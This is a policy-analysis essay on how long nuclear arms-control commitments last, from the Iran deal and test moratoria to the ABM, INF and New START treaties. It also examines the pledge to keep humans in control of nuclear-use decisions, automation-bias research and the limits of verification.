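In July 2015 Iran reached a deal with six powers and the European Union that ran to more than 150 pages and was far more precise than the vague Lima sentence. Iran could enrich uranium only to 3.67%, far below weapons grade, and keep no more than about 203 kilograms of it (300 kilograms when measured as the compound uranium hexafluoride). International inspectors checked compliance with cameras and measuring equipment. In exchange, the other side lifted sanctions. The deal was still a political commitment. The State Department told Congress that the document was not a treaty and that nobody had signed it.

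Trump, who had campaigned against the Iran nuclear deal, withdrew the United States from it in May 2018, although inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was within its limits. He could leave on his own authority because Obama had never sought the Senate's consent to the deal.

Iran stayed within the limits for about a year and then began to exceed them in stages. In February 2021 it stopped the extra monitoring it had accepted under the deal, according to the U.S. State Department (2023). Officials noted that this did not violate the NPT. By October 2022 Iran had 3,673.7 kilograms of enriched uranium, about eighteen times the deal's limit, and had enriched some of it to 60%. In 2025 the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites.

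Verification let everyone know who was keeping the Iran nuclear deal and when each side stopped. Inspectors could reassure someone who worried that Iran was cheating, but they could not win over Trump. He also objected to the deal's terms, which included limits that would expire and did not cover missiles.

### The pause in nuclear testing

The five nuclear-weapon states stopped testing one after another in the 1990s, ending with China in July 1996. That September the UN General Assembly adopted a treaty banning all nuclear explosions, but it has never entered into force. The US Senate rejected it in 1999, and China has not ratified it. Separate national promises not to test, which governments call moratoria, have held since 1996.

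Other countries can check promises not to test nuclear weapons fairly well. A worldwide network of monitoring stations, built for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, picks up even quite small explosions and detected all six of North Korea's tests. Self-interest has also helped keep the United States from testing. The directors of its weapons laboratories certify every year that they don't need explosive tests, and the country learned so much from its roughly 1,000 earlier tests that it would probably gain less than its rivals from a general return to testing.

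The argument over the nuclear testing moratorium has mostly been about very small tests. The United States says the moratorium rules out any explosive nuclear chain reaction, however weak, and has accused Russia and China of conducting experiments that break this standard. When American officials made such a charge in 2020, Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, denied that Russia had departed from "our obligations stemming from our unilateral moratorium", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Makes Noncompliance Charges*. Ryabkov described a voluntary policy as a source of obligations, as officials do when a norm has taken hold.

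The norm has weakened since. Russia withdrew its ratification of the test ban treaty in November 2023. In October 2025 Trump ordered the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. In *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, Lewis and Stein (2025) pointed out that the Department of Energy, not the Department of War, tests nuclear weapons, and that later statements by the vice president and the defence secretary did not clarify the order. Russia's defence minister responded that it was advisable to begin preparing for full-scale tests immediately. Kristensen and colleagues note that a Russian test would conflict with Moscow's earlier position that it would not resume testing unless the United States did.

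By late 2026 none of the five was known to have conducted a full-scale test. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, warned in August that even considering one was dangerous (Lederer, 2026, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*). The United States had set off conventional explosives in a tunnel to study "decoupled" tests, in which a country muffles a nuclear explosion by detonating it inside a large cavity. Trevithick (2026), in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, reports that the aim was to get better at detecting the secret tests that Washington accuses China of conducting.

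After thirty years of restraint, states still disagree about whether a very small nuclear explosion counts as a test, and accusations of such explosions have become a reason to threaten large ones. Researchers who study how norms decay would recognise this shift from arguing about how a rule applies to arguing about whether to keep it. Disputes over how much software "human control" permits could develop in the same way.

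### What the cases have in common

| Promise | Could others check it? | Changes of leader | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war must never be fought, 1985 | No | Many, and the Soviet Union dissolved | Leaders still repeat it |
| Tactical weapons, 1991–92 | Only through intelligence | Yeltsin replaced Gorbachev within months | The US carried it out; Russia did so in large part |
| Detargeting, 1994 and 1998 | No | All the original leaders left | Stands on paper; conduct unknown |
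| Budapest Memorandum, 1994 | Yes, any invasion would be obvious | Putin replaced Yeltsin | Ukraine gave up its warheads; Russia invaded |
| Test moratoria, 1990s | Yes, except for very small tests | Many | No known full-scale test by the five since 1996; in doubt since 2025 |
| Commercial hacking, 2015 | Partly, by victims and security companies | Trump replaced Obama | Fewer intrusions at first; the US found violations in 2018 |
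| Iran deal, 2015 | Yes, by inspectors | Trump replaced Obama | The US left in 2018; Iran exceeded the limits from 2019 |

These seven promises can suggest what helps a political commitment last, but they are too few and too famous to show how often such commitments do. The U.S. State Department also lists three statements, from 1994, 2005 and 2018, in which North Korea made nuclear promises that it did not keep. Including them would make the record look much worse, while including the many minor understandings that officials keep without anyone noticing would make it look better.

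Changes of leader threatened these promises less than one might expect. The Iranian case was the only one in which a new leader ended a promise mainly because he disliked it, and he had told voters that he would. Yeltsin renewed Gorbachev's pledges even though he came to power with different supporters, a change that research on leader turnover associates with broken commitments. In the other cases, promises ran into trouble when relations soured, sometimes under the same leader who had made them. This record suggests that the Lima sentence is fairly safe from elections, because no American politician campaigns against human control of nuclear weapons, and that a long confrontation over Taiwan would be a greater danger.

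Verification did not decide which promises survived. The Iran deal had the best inspections, yet the United States left it in less than three years, while detargeting had no inspections and nobody has disowned it. An unverifiable promise tends to last because nobody can prove a breach, and a government that is never accused has no reason to withdraw. Its survival is therefore worth less to the countries relying on it, and is not a reason for governments to avoid verification.

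The promises with the largest practical results were those that governments carried out quickly and could not easily reverse. The United States destroyed its nuclear artillery shells, and Ukraine shipped its warheads away. The human control pledge includes no such step. The nearest equivalent would be for Russia to dismantle Perimeter, or for another government to give up a specific automated system. Without such a step, the pledge most resembles detargeting, which suggests that presidents could still be reaffirming it decades from now regardless of how their command systems had changed.

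## Whether treaties last longer than political promises

The best-known nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow have all ended, so it makes sense to ask what a treaty would add to the human control pledge before asking how to get one.

### What legal form adds

An American president needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate to ratify a treaty. This takes time, but it produces hearings, reports and a vote that later officials have to take into account. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 barred the United States and the Soviet Union from defending their whole territory against missiles. In October 1985 the Reagan administration announced that the treaty allowed far more testing of space-based defences than the United States had previously acknowledged. Sam Nunn, a Democratic senator, reviewed the 1972 record and concluded that the Senate had agreed to the stricter reading.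 Congress then refused to pay for tests that the stricter reading ruled out. The Lima sentence has no such Senate record for a senator to consult.

Treaties also tend to define duties precisely enough for someone to catch a breach. The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outward. In 1983 American satellites spotted one under construction deep in Siberia, near Krasnoyarsk. The United States raised it in the Standing Consultative Commission, a joint body the two governments had set up for such complaints. Moscow insisted for years that the radar was for tracking objects in space, but in 1989 the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted that it broke the treaty, and the Soviet Union dismantled it. The treaty was not the only reason, since Gorbachev badly wanted better relations by then, but its rule on where radars could stand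 made the Krasnoyarsk radar a breach in the first place.

A government can drop a political commitment by no longer mentioning it, whereas a party to the ABM Treaty had to give six months' notice before leaving and explain which extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests. A notice requirement would be especially useful for human control, because most governments would need years to automate a launch, and their rivals would learn of the plan long before the system worked. It would not help against a government that meant to automate in secret.

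A treaty cannot provide a court that can make a nuclear power obey. In 2014 the Marshall Islands, where the United States once tested nuclear weapons, sued all nine nuclear-armed states at the International Court of Justice for failing to pursue disarmament. Only Britain, India and Pakistan had accepted the court's general jurisdiction, so only those cases went ahead. In 2016 the judges dismissed them, finding that no legal dispute had existed when the Marshall Islands filed. A country that wins at the court can ask the UN Security Council to enforce the judgment, but the United States, Russia, China, France and Britain can each veto enforcement. Lipson (1991) notes in *Why are some international agreements informal?* that a state can always withdraw from a treaty in practice, even if the treaty gives it no right to.

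American courts have not kept presidents in treaties. Barry Goldwater sued Jimmy Carter for ending the defence treaty with Taiwan without the Senate's consent, and the Supreme Court ordered the case dismissed in 1979. A president therefore needs the votes of 67 senators to join a treaty but can usually leave one without anyone's approval. Congress can restrict this power, and in 2023 it barred presidents from leaving NATO on their own, though no court has tested that law.

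### What the statistics show

*Giving the Treaty a Purpose* (Nyarko, 2019), the largest study of whether legal form makes promises last, compares American treaties with executive agreements, which do not need the approval of two-thirds of the Senate. Most executive agreements rest on an act that both houses of Congress passed by simple majority, often one that authorised a whole class of agreements in advance. On matters within the president's own powers, such as command of the armed forces, the president can conclude an agreement alone and only has to report it to Congress. International law treats treaties and both kinds of executive agreement as equally binding.

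Nyarko used survival analysis, a method that medical researchers use to study how long patients live, to examine all 7,966 treaties and executive agreements reported in the official series *Treaties in Force* from 1982 to 2012. He counted an agreement as ended in the year it dropped out of the series. Treaties lasted significantly longer than executive agreements, even after he controlled for the president, the subject, the partner country and whether the president's opponents controlled Congress. The proposed explanation is that Senate consent takes political effort to win, so a president who makes that effort shows other governments that the promise is serious.

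Treaties may last longer than political promises because presidents choose the treaty form for promises they already intend to keep. Taking a half-hearted promise through the Senate would not necessarily make it last. Controlling for a deal's subject or partner cannot remove this selection problem, because neither measures how much the president cared about the deal.

Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, raised a different objection, that governments design many agreements to end. For example, the United States and Taiwan concluded four successive food-aid agreements between 1957 and 1967, adjusting the goods and quantities each time. Agreements like these count as deaths in Nyarko's data, even though the cooperation continued. Koremenos compared ending such an agreement to stopping treatment on a broken limb because it has healed.

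Suppose the United States concludes 100 treaties and 100 executive agreements, and every party keeps all of them. Twenty of the treaties and seventy of the executive agreements are set to expire after five years. Ten years later, eighty treaties and thirty executive agreements are still in force, so treaties look far more durable even though nobody has broken an agreement. The real imbalance may be smaller, but in a random sample that included 76 agreements with American participation, Koremenos found that executive agreements were far more likely than treaties to have a fixed term.

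Neither study covered promises with no legal force. Nyarko compared one kind of binding agreement with another, so the result cannot show how long a promise in a readout is likely to last. Most of the agreements in the sample also deal with routine business, and only a tiny share are nuclear treaties.

### How the nuclear treaties ended

| Treaty | In force | What it limited | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
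| ABM | 1972–2002 | Missile defences | The US withdrew to build defences it prohibited |
| INF | 1988–2019 | Ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | The US withdrew, accusing Russia of a breach |
| New START | 2011–2026 | Deployed long-range weapons | It reached its final expiry date |

George W. Bush gave notice of withdrawal from the ABM Treaty in December 2001, arguing that it stopped the United States from protecting itself against missile attacks by terrorists and small hostile states. Vladimir Putin called the decision a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia's security. The withdrawal took effect the following June, and the next day Russia renounced START II, an agreement on long-range missiles that had never entered into force. The ABM Treaty had lasted thirty years under presidents of both parties. Bush followed its rules for withdrawal, and he left because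 he wanted missile defenses that it prohibited.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty worked well at first, and Washington and Moscow had destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles under it by 1991. In 2014, American officials publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied this and accused the United States of violations in turn. The treaty's complaints body met in 2016 and 2017 but settled nothing. The similar body for the ABM Treaty had at least kept the Krasnoyarsk dispute under discussion until Moscow gave way. Trump administration officials also complained that China, which had never joined the INF Treaty, was free to build the missiles it banned. The United States withdrew in August 2019.

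A political promise then partly replaced the INF Treaty. Russia said it would not be the first to deploy missiles of this kind in any region where the United States did not deploy its own. NATO did not believe the offer because it thought Russia had already deployed the banned missile, and in August 2025 Russia announced that it no longer felt bound by the promise. The promise had lasted six years, compared with 31 for the treaty. But relations were far worse when Russia made the promise than when Reagan and Gorbachev signed the treaty, which could explain most of the difference.

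New START capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads. It ran for ten years and could be extended once by up to five, which Joe Biden and Putin did in 2021. Putin suspended Russia's participation in February 2023 but promised to stay within the limits, so the treaty partly depended on a political promise for its last three years. It expired on 5 February 2026. According to Perry World House, the war in Ukraine and American worries about China's growing arsenal were among the main obstacles to extending it.

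The ABM and INF treaties lasted about as long as the test moratoria and the detargeting promise have so far. But this comparison makes political promises look more durable than they are, because a government can abandon one without saying so. When the United States left the ABM and INF treaties, every other government knew the date and the official reason, whereas Russia never announced that it had dropped its 1991 pledge on warheads for its ground forces.

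### What remains of New START

Washington and Moscow do not appear to have jointly promised to stay within New START's limits. In September 2025, Putin offered to keep to them for a year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides discussed a future agreement. That period would have ended in August. Neither side had publicly defined "drastic".

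Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), published as the six months ended, reported that Washington had shown no interest in keeping the limits and wanted a "better" agreement that included China. A source told the newspaper that there was no dialogue and that Moscow saw no point in making further proposals. Bekniyazov's *Гатилов: Позиция Вашингтона не позволила продлить СНВ-3* (2026) reported remarks made in July by Gennady Gatilov, Russia's envoy to the UN in Geneva. He said that the United States had not officially announced an increase in warheads but had confirmed that it was ready to load extra ones and convert some aircraft to carry nuclear weapons. Gatilov has an interest in blaming Washington, but even he did not say in this account that the United States had gone over the limits.

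The Kremlin's spokesman said in September that talks on replacing New START should have begun "yesterday", according to DeCamp's *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'* (2026). In November, Russia and its allies still regretted that nobody had accepted Russia's offer to keep the treaty's limits, according to Sputnik's *CSTO Regret That Russia's Idea to Keep Status Quo of New START* (2026). A week later in Shenzhen, Trump, Xi and Putin promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, without any steps towards new limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

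Informal limits worked better in the 1980s. Carter signed the SALT II treaty on long-range weapons in 1979, but the Senate never voted on it. Ronald Reagan had campaigned against SALT II and complained as president that it "simply legitimizes an arms race". Yet in March 1981 the State Department said that the United States "would not undercut" the treaty if the Soviet Union showed the same restraint. Reagan's officials argued about this for another year before he made the promise himself. Lipson records that Reagan repeated it in June 1985, though by then he was accusing Moscow of violations. The United States exceeded the limits in late 1986.

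SALT II therefore restrained Reagan for more than five years, even though he opposed it and it was never ratified. It helped that the treaty set precise limits, because Reagan could adopt them without negotiating new ones and officials could argue about whether a particular missile was allowed. New START left behind equally precise limits, which the United States and Russia could still adopt quickly. The Lima sentence contains no comparably definite terms.

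### Why governments choose informal promises

Lipson argues that governments make informal promises even on important subjects, as Kennedy and Khrushchev did to end the Cuban missile crisis. Governments choose them to avoid a highly visible pledge and a fight over ratification, to act quickly and quietly, and to leave themselves room to change or abandon the bargain. Because they stake less of their reputation, they also give the other side less to rely on. Abbott and Snidal (2000), in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, accept that "hard" law, meaning precise and binding duties that a third party can interpret, has real advantages. But they find that states often prefer something looser on at least one of these points, partly because governments are uncertain and may want to see how an arrangement works before committing to it.

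Speed clearly mattered in Lima because Biden was about to leave office and no treaty could have got through the Senate in time. It matters much less now that officials have had two years since Lima and no known danger requires them to finish by a particular date.

The case for flexibility is more mixed. Nobody can say which warning or planning tasks software will do in ten years, so a detailed list of permitted uses could go out of date. But the rule that a person decides whether to use nuclear weapons does not depend on how good the software is. Perry World House also argues that technology would overtake an agreement more slowly than people claim, because armed forces take years to absorb a new capability. It adds that companies have already published some of their AI standards and testing practices. Negotiators could refer to those without revealing anything about a secret system.

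The pledge should be public, since it can only reassure people who know about it, but the talks that would make it more specific are better kept secret. For example, an American officer might privately explain to a Chinese counterpart how crews confirm a warning, which neither government would want to publish.

Easy exit is a drawback in a human control pledge, because most of the pledge's value lies in other governments' belief that it will hold in a crisis, when a frightened leader might want to abandon it. A government that values the right to leave quickly signals to its rivals that it may plan to leave, or at least that it has doubts about staying. The exception is a state that would refuse any binding text. A non-binding promise from Russia, for example, would be better than none.

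Koremenos's work suggests that giving a binding agreement a fixed term can combine flexibility with legal force. The 1962 coffee agreement between exporting and importing countries set export quotas for a limited period, and governments renegotiated the shares in 1968, 1976 and 1983. Binding quotas were easier to accept because they would expire. A five-year agreement on human control would let officials revise the technical parts and would require each new president to say whether the promise still stood. The danger is that the term could run out while the two sides are barely talking, as happened with New START.

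### Could the pledge become binding

Most proposals to strengthen the pledge have not called for a treaty. Almost any kind of signed text could include Tianjiao Jiang's red lines and shared definition from the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue. Perry World House has started a project to find measures that Beijing and different kinds of American leaders might accept. It considers the overlap between AI and nuclear weapons more promising than either subject alone, because worry about AI has given diplomats some momentum while ordinary arms control has stalled.

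In the United States, the hardest obstacle to a treaty is getting the Senate's consent. The Senate rejected the nuclear test ban in 1999 after years of negotiation, and observers considered the vote the worst foreign policy defeat of Bill Clinton's presidency (Bower, 2008). *The Ratification Premium* (Kreps, Saunders and Schultz, 2018) explains why such votes are easier for hawks, politicians who put more weight on military strength. In its model, the president knows whether the other country can be trusted, but the senator with the deciding vote does not. A dovish president might want to cut weapons even if the other side would cheat, so the senator learns little when that president says a deal is safe.

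Suppose the senator thinks there is an even chance that the other country will keep its word. A hawkish president would always sign with a trustworthy country, but only one time in ten with an untrustworthy one. The hawk's signature raises the senator's estimate to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.05), or about 91%. A dove who would sign in both cases leaves it at 50%. (The numbers are invented.)

Dovish presidents can still win approval for treaties, but they have to concede more. They need the support of a hawkish defence specialist in Congress, which they can get by agreeing to military spending in areas the treaty does not cover. That support remains convincing even when everyone knows about the spending, provided the specialist is hawkish enough to reject a dangerous treaty despite the same offer. Kreps and colleagues compared Richard Nixon's first SALT agreements with Carter's SALT II, and Bush's 2002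 treaty on warhead cuts with Barack Obama's New START. Nixon and Bush had no trouble winning approval. Carter came close to a bargain over defence spending before a series of crises made the Soviet Union look too dangerous. Obama won approval by agreeing to a major modernisation of the nuclear arsenal.

A human control treaty ought to be easier to ratify. It would cut no weapons, and the United States already follows the principle, so senators would not have to fear giving up something that China kept. Trump would also be a hawk asking for a modest agreement, and Democrats such as Ed Markey already favour the idea. Under the model, these are close to the best conditions for ratification. But the opposing party still gains by denying a president a victory, and many senators would ask why they should ratify a promise that nobody can check.

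A president could avoid the Senate with an executive agreement. A close precedent is the agreement that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in September 1971, which took effect the same day. Each country agreed to maintain and improve its safeguards against the accidental or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The agreement has no inspections and no end date, and each side improves its safeguards only "as it deems necessary". France and Britain made similar agreements with the Soviet Union later in the decade. A promise to keep humans in control could easily take the same form. It would bind the United States under international law as fully as a treaty, but if Nyarko is right, a later president could drop it more easily than a treaty.

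The number of nuclear powers is a serious obstacle to limits on weapons. Perry World House doubts that the Cold War model can work for three "peers". If two of the three states each want to match both rivals combined, both can succeed only if the third disarms. Call the three arsenals *a*, *b* and *c*. If *a* must be at least *b* + *c*, and *b* must be at least *a* + *c*, adding the two conditions shows that *c* must be zero.

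Keeping humans in control does not require countries to balance numbers against each other. The United States can leave the decision to a person whatever Russia and China do, and all three governments can promise to do so at once. An agreement between the United States and China would still be worth having without Russia, though it would leave out the country that built Perimeter.

China has traditionally refused to negotiate limits with the United States and Russia until those countries make deep cuts. The Arms Control Association notes that Xi did not repeat that condition in Shenzhen, but one omission does not show that the policy has changed. Trump told Fox News that when asked for restraint, China asks whether the United States will reduce its arsenal by 2,000 weapons. Perry World House considers it essential to understand China's own thinking, and points to a 2025 article by the Chinese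 scholar Wu Riqiang, *Keeping Pace with the Times*, on China's arms control tradition, its new challenges and "nuclear learning". The term "learning" implies that the tradition can change, and the Lima sentence may be a small example.

China's demand for cuts concerns the number of weapons, so it gives Beijing no obvious reason to refuse a binding text on human control. In February 2024 China proposed a treaty on no first use, which would also regulate how leaders behave without counting weapons. Beijing seems less opposed to legal promises than to disclosure, which American senators are likely to want. An agreement without inspections might therefore be acceptable in Beijing but fail in Washington, and adding inspections might reverse that.

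Negotiators would also have to decide what the text covers. In 1972 Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed a set of Basic Principles so vague that, in Lipson's account, they gave the false impression that Washington had accepted the Soviet view of peaceful coexistence. The political scientist Alexander George called parts of the document "a pseudoagreement". A signed text that did not define "human control" could mislead both sides in the same way. But wording that every party could accept might well be as narrow as the Lima sentence. The United States, Britain and France have already promised more than that without a treaty, and they would have to make sure that a narrower binding text did not become an excuse to do less.

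## What would break the promise, and whether anyone could tell

A narrower promise is harder to break. A government could comply with the exact wording of the Lima sentence and still run its nuclear forces in ways that few people would call human control.

There are now four versions of the human control pledge: the allied wording of 2022, the Lima sentence, UN resolution 80/23, and the agreement Scott Bessent described after Shenzhen. The table applies each to the same four cases. The verdicts are interpretations because, as SIPRI points out, states have not yet clearly defined which actions must stay under human oversight.

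| | Allied text, 2022 | Lima sentence, 2024 | Resolution 80/23, 2025 | Shenzhen, 2026 (Bessent's account) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Actions "critical to informing and executing" a decision on nuclear use | The decision to use nuclear weapons | The command systems as a whole | "Major military actions" |
| What humans must have | Control and involvement | Control | Control and oversight | Involvement |
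| AI filters warning data | Unclear | Allowed | Allowed with oversight | Allowed |
| AI drafts strike options | Unclear | Allowed | Allowed with oversight | Allowed |
| Leader has two minutes to approve an AI recommendation | Unclear | Allowed on a literal reading | Unclear | Allowed |
| Automatic retaliation after the leadership is lost | Breach | Breach, unless an earlier order counts as the decision | Breach | Breach, if the system counts as "SI" |

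The first two cases are close to what governments already want. *AI and nuclear command, control and communications* (2024), a study of the NPT's five nuclear-weapon states, found that all of them value AI for detecting threats early and supporting decisions. Under the UN resolution, a government could say that engineers oversee a warning filter by testing it every month.

Having algorithms draft strike options is more serious. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association warned in July 2026 that leaders with little time to act could receive a list of countermoves devised by algorithms. A president who picks from the list still makes the decision, but the list may not include waiting for better information. Writing it is almost certainly "critical" to informing the president, although none of the three allied governments has said so.

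No version of the pledge sets a minimum time for a decision. The preamble to the UN General Assembly's resolution expresses concern about "shortened action and response windows", but the demand that follows doesn't specify how much time a leader must have. A leader with two minutes to accept or reject a machine's advice still makes the final decision. Critics could argue under the 2022 text that such a leader is involved but not in control, and the government could answer that the enemy's missiles left no more time.

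Automatic retaliation is the clearest breach. A version of the Soviet Perimeter system that launched by itself, without duty officers to make the final decision, would break the 2022 text because no human would carry out the launch. Under the Lima sentence, a government could claim that its leader made the decision in advance by switching the system on. Bessent's version applies only to "SI", so it would not cover a machine built from seismic sensors and fixed rules, which contains no AI. The allied text and the Lima sentence don't mention AI, so they cover machines of any kind. Negotiators could accidentally narrow the next text by naming AI in it.

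National texts also vary. In May 2026 the Trump administration promised to keep a human in the loop "for informing and executing" the president's decisions, but dropped the earlier phrase "all actions critical to". The new wording could be stricter, because officials can no longer excuse automation by calling an action uncritical, or looser, because one person anywhere in the warning process might be enough to satisfy it. Section 1638, the American law on the subject, refers to "positive human actions" in executing the president's decisions, according to the Arms Control Association. That is hard to reconcile with having a human "on the loop", where a launch goes ahead unless somebody stops it.

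Russia also said in its report to the 2026 NPT conference that it ensures that human involvement and judgement "play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons", according to an unofficial translation quoted by the Arms Control Association. This appears to be Russia's first statement that can reasonably count as a human control pledge, and it came about six months after Russia voted against the UN resolution. Pakistan has said it supports the principle, and it endorsed the Seoul summit's document, which used the wider wording of 2022. On a generous count, all the nuclear-armed states except Israel and North Korea have now accepted the principle in some form, which makes seven of nine. But a "decisive role" would fit almost any arrangement, including Perimeter. Russia has also opposed using the term "meaningful human control" in international agreements because international law does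 not define it. It may therefore resist a shared definition of the kind Tianjiao Jiang proposed to the United States and China.

### Approval without control

The two-minute case is worrying because people often rely on automated advice more than it deserves, sometimes despite other evidence. Researchers call this automation bias. SIPRI's *Advancing governance at the nexus* (2025) found that efforts to govern AI in nuclear weapons had stayed centred on keeping a human in the loop, so automation bias could undermine most of them.

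No published experiment appears to have tested automation bias among the officers who run nuclear forces. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) provides the closest recent evidence. It tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025 and compared them with 702 members of the public from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022. The members of the public were aged 25 or under and had some university education.

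Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to judge whether each was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then usually received advice from an AI system or a human analyst, and could keep or change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether the adviser had been extensively tested.

The cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the public. These figures come from the easier rounds, in which the pictures showed everything people needed to check the advice. They also understate the risk, because they include trials in which the AI was right. When Kahn and colleagues kept only the trials with wrong AI advice, and adjusted for differences such as age and knowledge of AI, the figures rose to 8.3% for the cadets and 18.2% for the public.

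Both groups also rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, which the researchers interpret as too much distrust. That result seems less reliable. The 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, with AI advice in four of the nine conditions, which should have produced about 524 trials with AI advice. The paper counts 516, so the 45% probably includes many people who kept their first answer because the AI agreed with it.

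Too much distrust of computers can still be deadly. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner even though, by Kahn and colleagues' account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified it as civilian. Stanislav Petrov, by contrast, was right to doubt his computer in 1983. Requiring a human in the loop does not give that person a way to know whether the computer is right.

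Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training helps, though they cannot prove it. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they believed the adviser had been thoroughly tested (8.5% against 4.6%), and whether the adviser was a machine made little difference. Deferring to a well-tested adviser is generally sensible, but it is less reassuring in a warning centre, where commanders will presumably assure officers that the system has passed every test. The paper also cites a 2016 review which found that people make more of these errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies, so officers may be least likely to doubt a warning system that has been right for twenty years.

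The cadets were working for a tiny amount of course credit and could check a wing shape by eye, whereas a president cannot check a missile track. The effort needed to correct a system also seems to matter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment with 2,784 people, who were less likely to correct an AI system's wrong suggestions when doing so took more work. In the two-minute case, the leader can accept the recommendation with a word but may not have enough time to question it.

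Adding people helps only if they judge independently. At the cadets' rate of 8.3%, the chance that three officers judging independently would all accept the same wrong advice is 0.083 × 0.083 × 0.083, or about one in 1,750. If all three look at the same processed display and defer to one another, the chance could be close to one in twelve. A government could describe both arrangements as having three humans in the loop. Kahn and colleagues note that standing orders can cause the same problem without any bias if they require staff to trust software more than its accuracy warrants.

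### Why outsiders might never know

Satellites can photograph a missile silo, but a warning centre looks the same from orbit whether officers or software judge the radar data. Inspectors on the ground might not do much better. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) notes that inspectors at AI data centres would find no physical traces to distinguish permitted computations from prohibited ones. Even inspectors who could read all the code in a warning centre could confirm only what was installed that day. Engineers could replace it after the inspectors left, much as missile crews can change their targets in seconds.

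War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* concludes that there would be no simple way to verify the declarations even if every nuclear-armed state made one. Outsiders would more likely learn of a breach from insiders. Much of what outsiders know about Perimeter came from officers who had worked on it, and scholars wrote about Eisenhower's predelegation only decades after he approved it.

A breach would also be easier to discover in the United States than in China. The head of US Strategic Command testifies publicly to Congress, American companies advertise their defence contracts, and reporters write about both. China has no equivalent, so the United States can hardly check China's promise, whereas China can check the American one a little without spying. A breach is most likely to stay hidden if it is gradual, with a government automating for speed and seeing no reason to mention it.

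Counting missiles is far easier. Under New START, the United States and Russia could each carry out up to 18 inspections a year. Inspectors at a missile base could count the warheads on a missile, but covers hid the design, so they learned little beyond the number. *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*, from the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, recounts Russia's departure from the treaty's transparency process in 2023. Even after that, American satellites could still count silos and submarines, though not the warheads inside each missile.

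Kimball wants the five recognised nuclear powers to freeze their long-range launchers at current numbers, partly because intelligence agencies could check this from a distance. Russia and the United States have fewer than 800 each, China has an estimated 550 including empty silos, and France and Britain have about 96 between them. Human control can't be expressed as a comparable number, so agencies couldn't check a promise to maintain it in the same way.

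### What a country would have to reveal

A country could in principle prove it was keeping the pledge by letting rivals see everything. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains why countries seldom do this. Monitoring has to reveal enough to catch a cheater, but not so much that the monitoring side could use the information to win a war. Sometimes no level of access meets both conditions, and then no deal is possible even if both sides would be better off with one.

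They set this out in a model in which one state may arm in secret and another watches. If the armed forces stay closed to inspectors, a deal can hold only when

[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)] × *S* ≥ *λ* × *G* − *k*

This leaves out the model's discount for the future. The chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period is *λ*, and *τ* is the chance that spies or satellites notice it. *S* is the value the deal creates by avoiding an arms race or war, which is the most a cheater can lose. *G* is the gain from success, and *k* is the cost of trying. The part in square brackets is the total chance that the cheating is discovered, because the model assumes that everyone immediately learns of a successful effort.

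Suppose, using invented numbers, that *λ* is 0.2, *S* is 10, *G* is 20 and *k* is 1. The right side is 3 and the left side is 2 + 8*τ*, so the deal holds if the chance of detection is at least 12.5%. Software is a harder case because a finished system can stay secret. If the rival could learn of it only by monitoring, the bracket would shrink to *τ* and the required chance of detection would rise to 30%, while the chance of detecting software by satellite is close to zero.

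The same formula explains why the pledge may be holding now without any monitoring. If a government sees little benefit in automating, so that *G* is only 4, the right side falls to −0.2 and the government has no reason to cheat even if nobody is watching. Coe and Vaynman set this case aside as uninteresting because it requires no deal, but it may describe the human control pledge in calm times. Verification would start to matter if a long confrontation made automation look more valuable, and by then rivals would be less willing to let each other inspect.

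Coe and Vaynman find the same trade-off in three very different periods. They argue that Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections after the 1991 Gulf War because it feared that Washington would use the information to overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it had something to hide. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses, while France would not accept limits without inspections. The most successful agreement of those years covered only large warships, which spies could count. In the Cold War, the superpowers mostly limited weapons that each could monitor by itself.

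Nuclear command is close to the worst case for inspection. An inspector who learned how a warning system separates real missiles from false alarms would also learn how to fool it. A map of the links between leaders and launch crews would show an attacker which ones to cut. Inspections could therefore increase the fear of a disarming strike, which is the main reason a government might want automatic retaliation.

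The warships suggest another approach, limiting something visible that affects human control. Two minutes is a short time partly because some countries keep missiles ready to launch on warning. Kimball also wants nuclear-armed states to move away from plans for prompt retaliation, which would give leaders longer to question a machine's output. Rivals could partly check such a change if it involved storing warheads away from missiles. But a country that fears losing its weapons in a first strike would be reluctant to make them slower to use.

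*Dual Use Deception* argues that the trade-off between detecting violations and disclosing secrets depends on how a technology combines civilian and military uses. AI looks like a difficult case because the same chips and methods can serve a bank, a hospital or a missile force.

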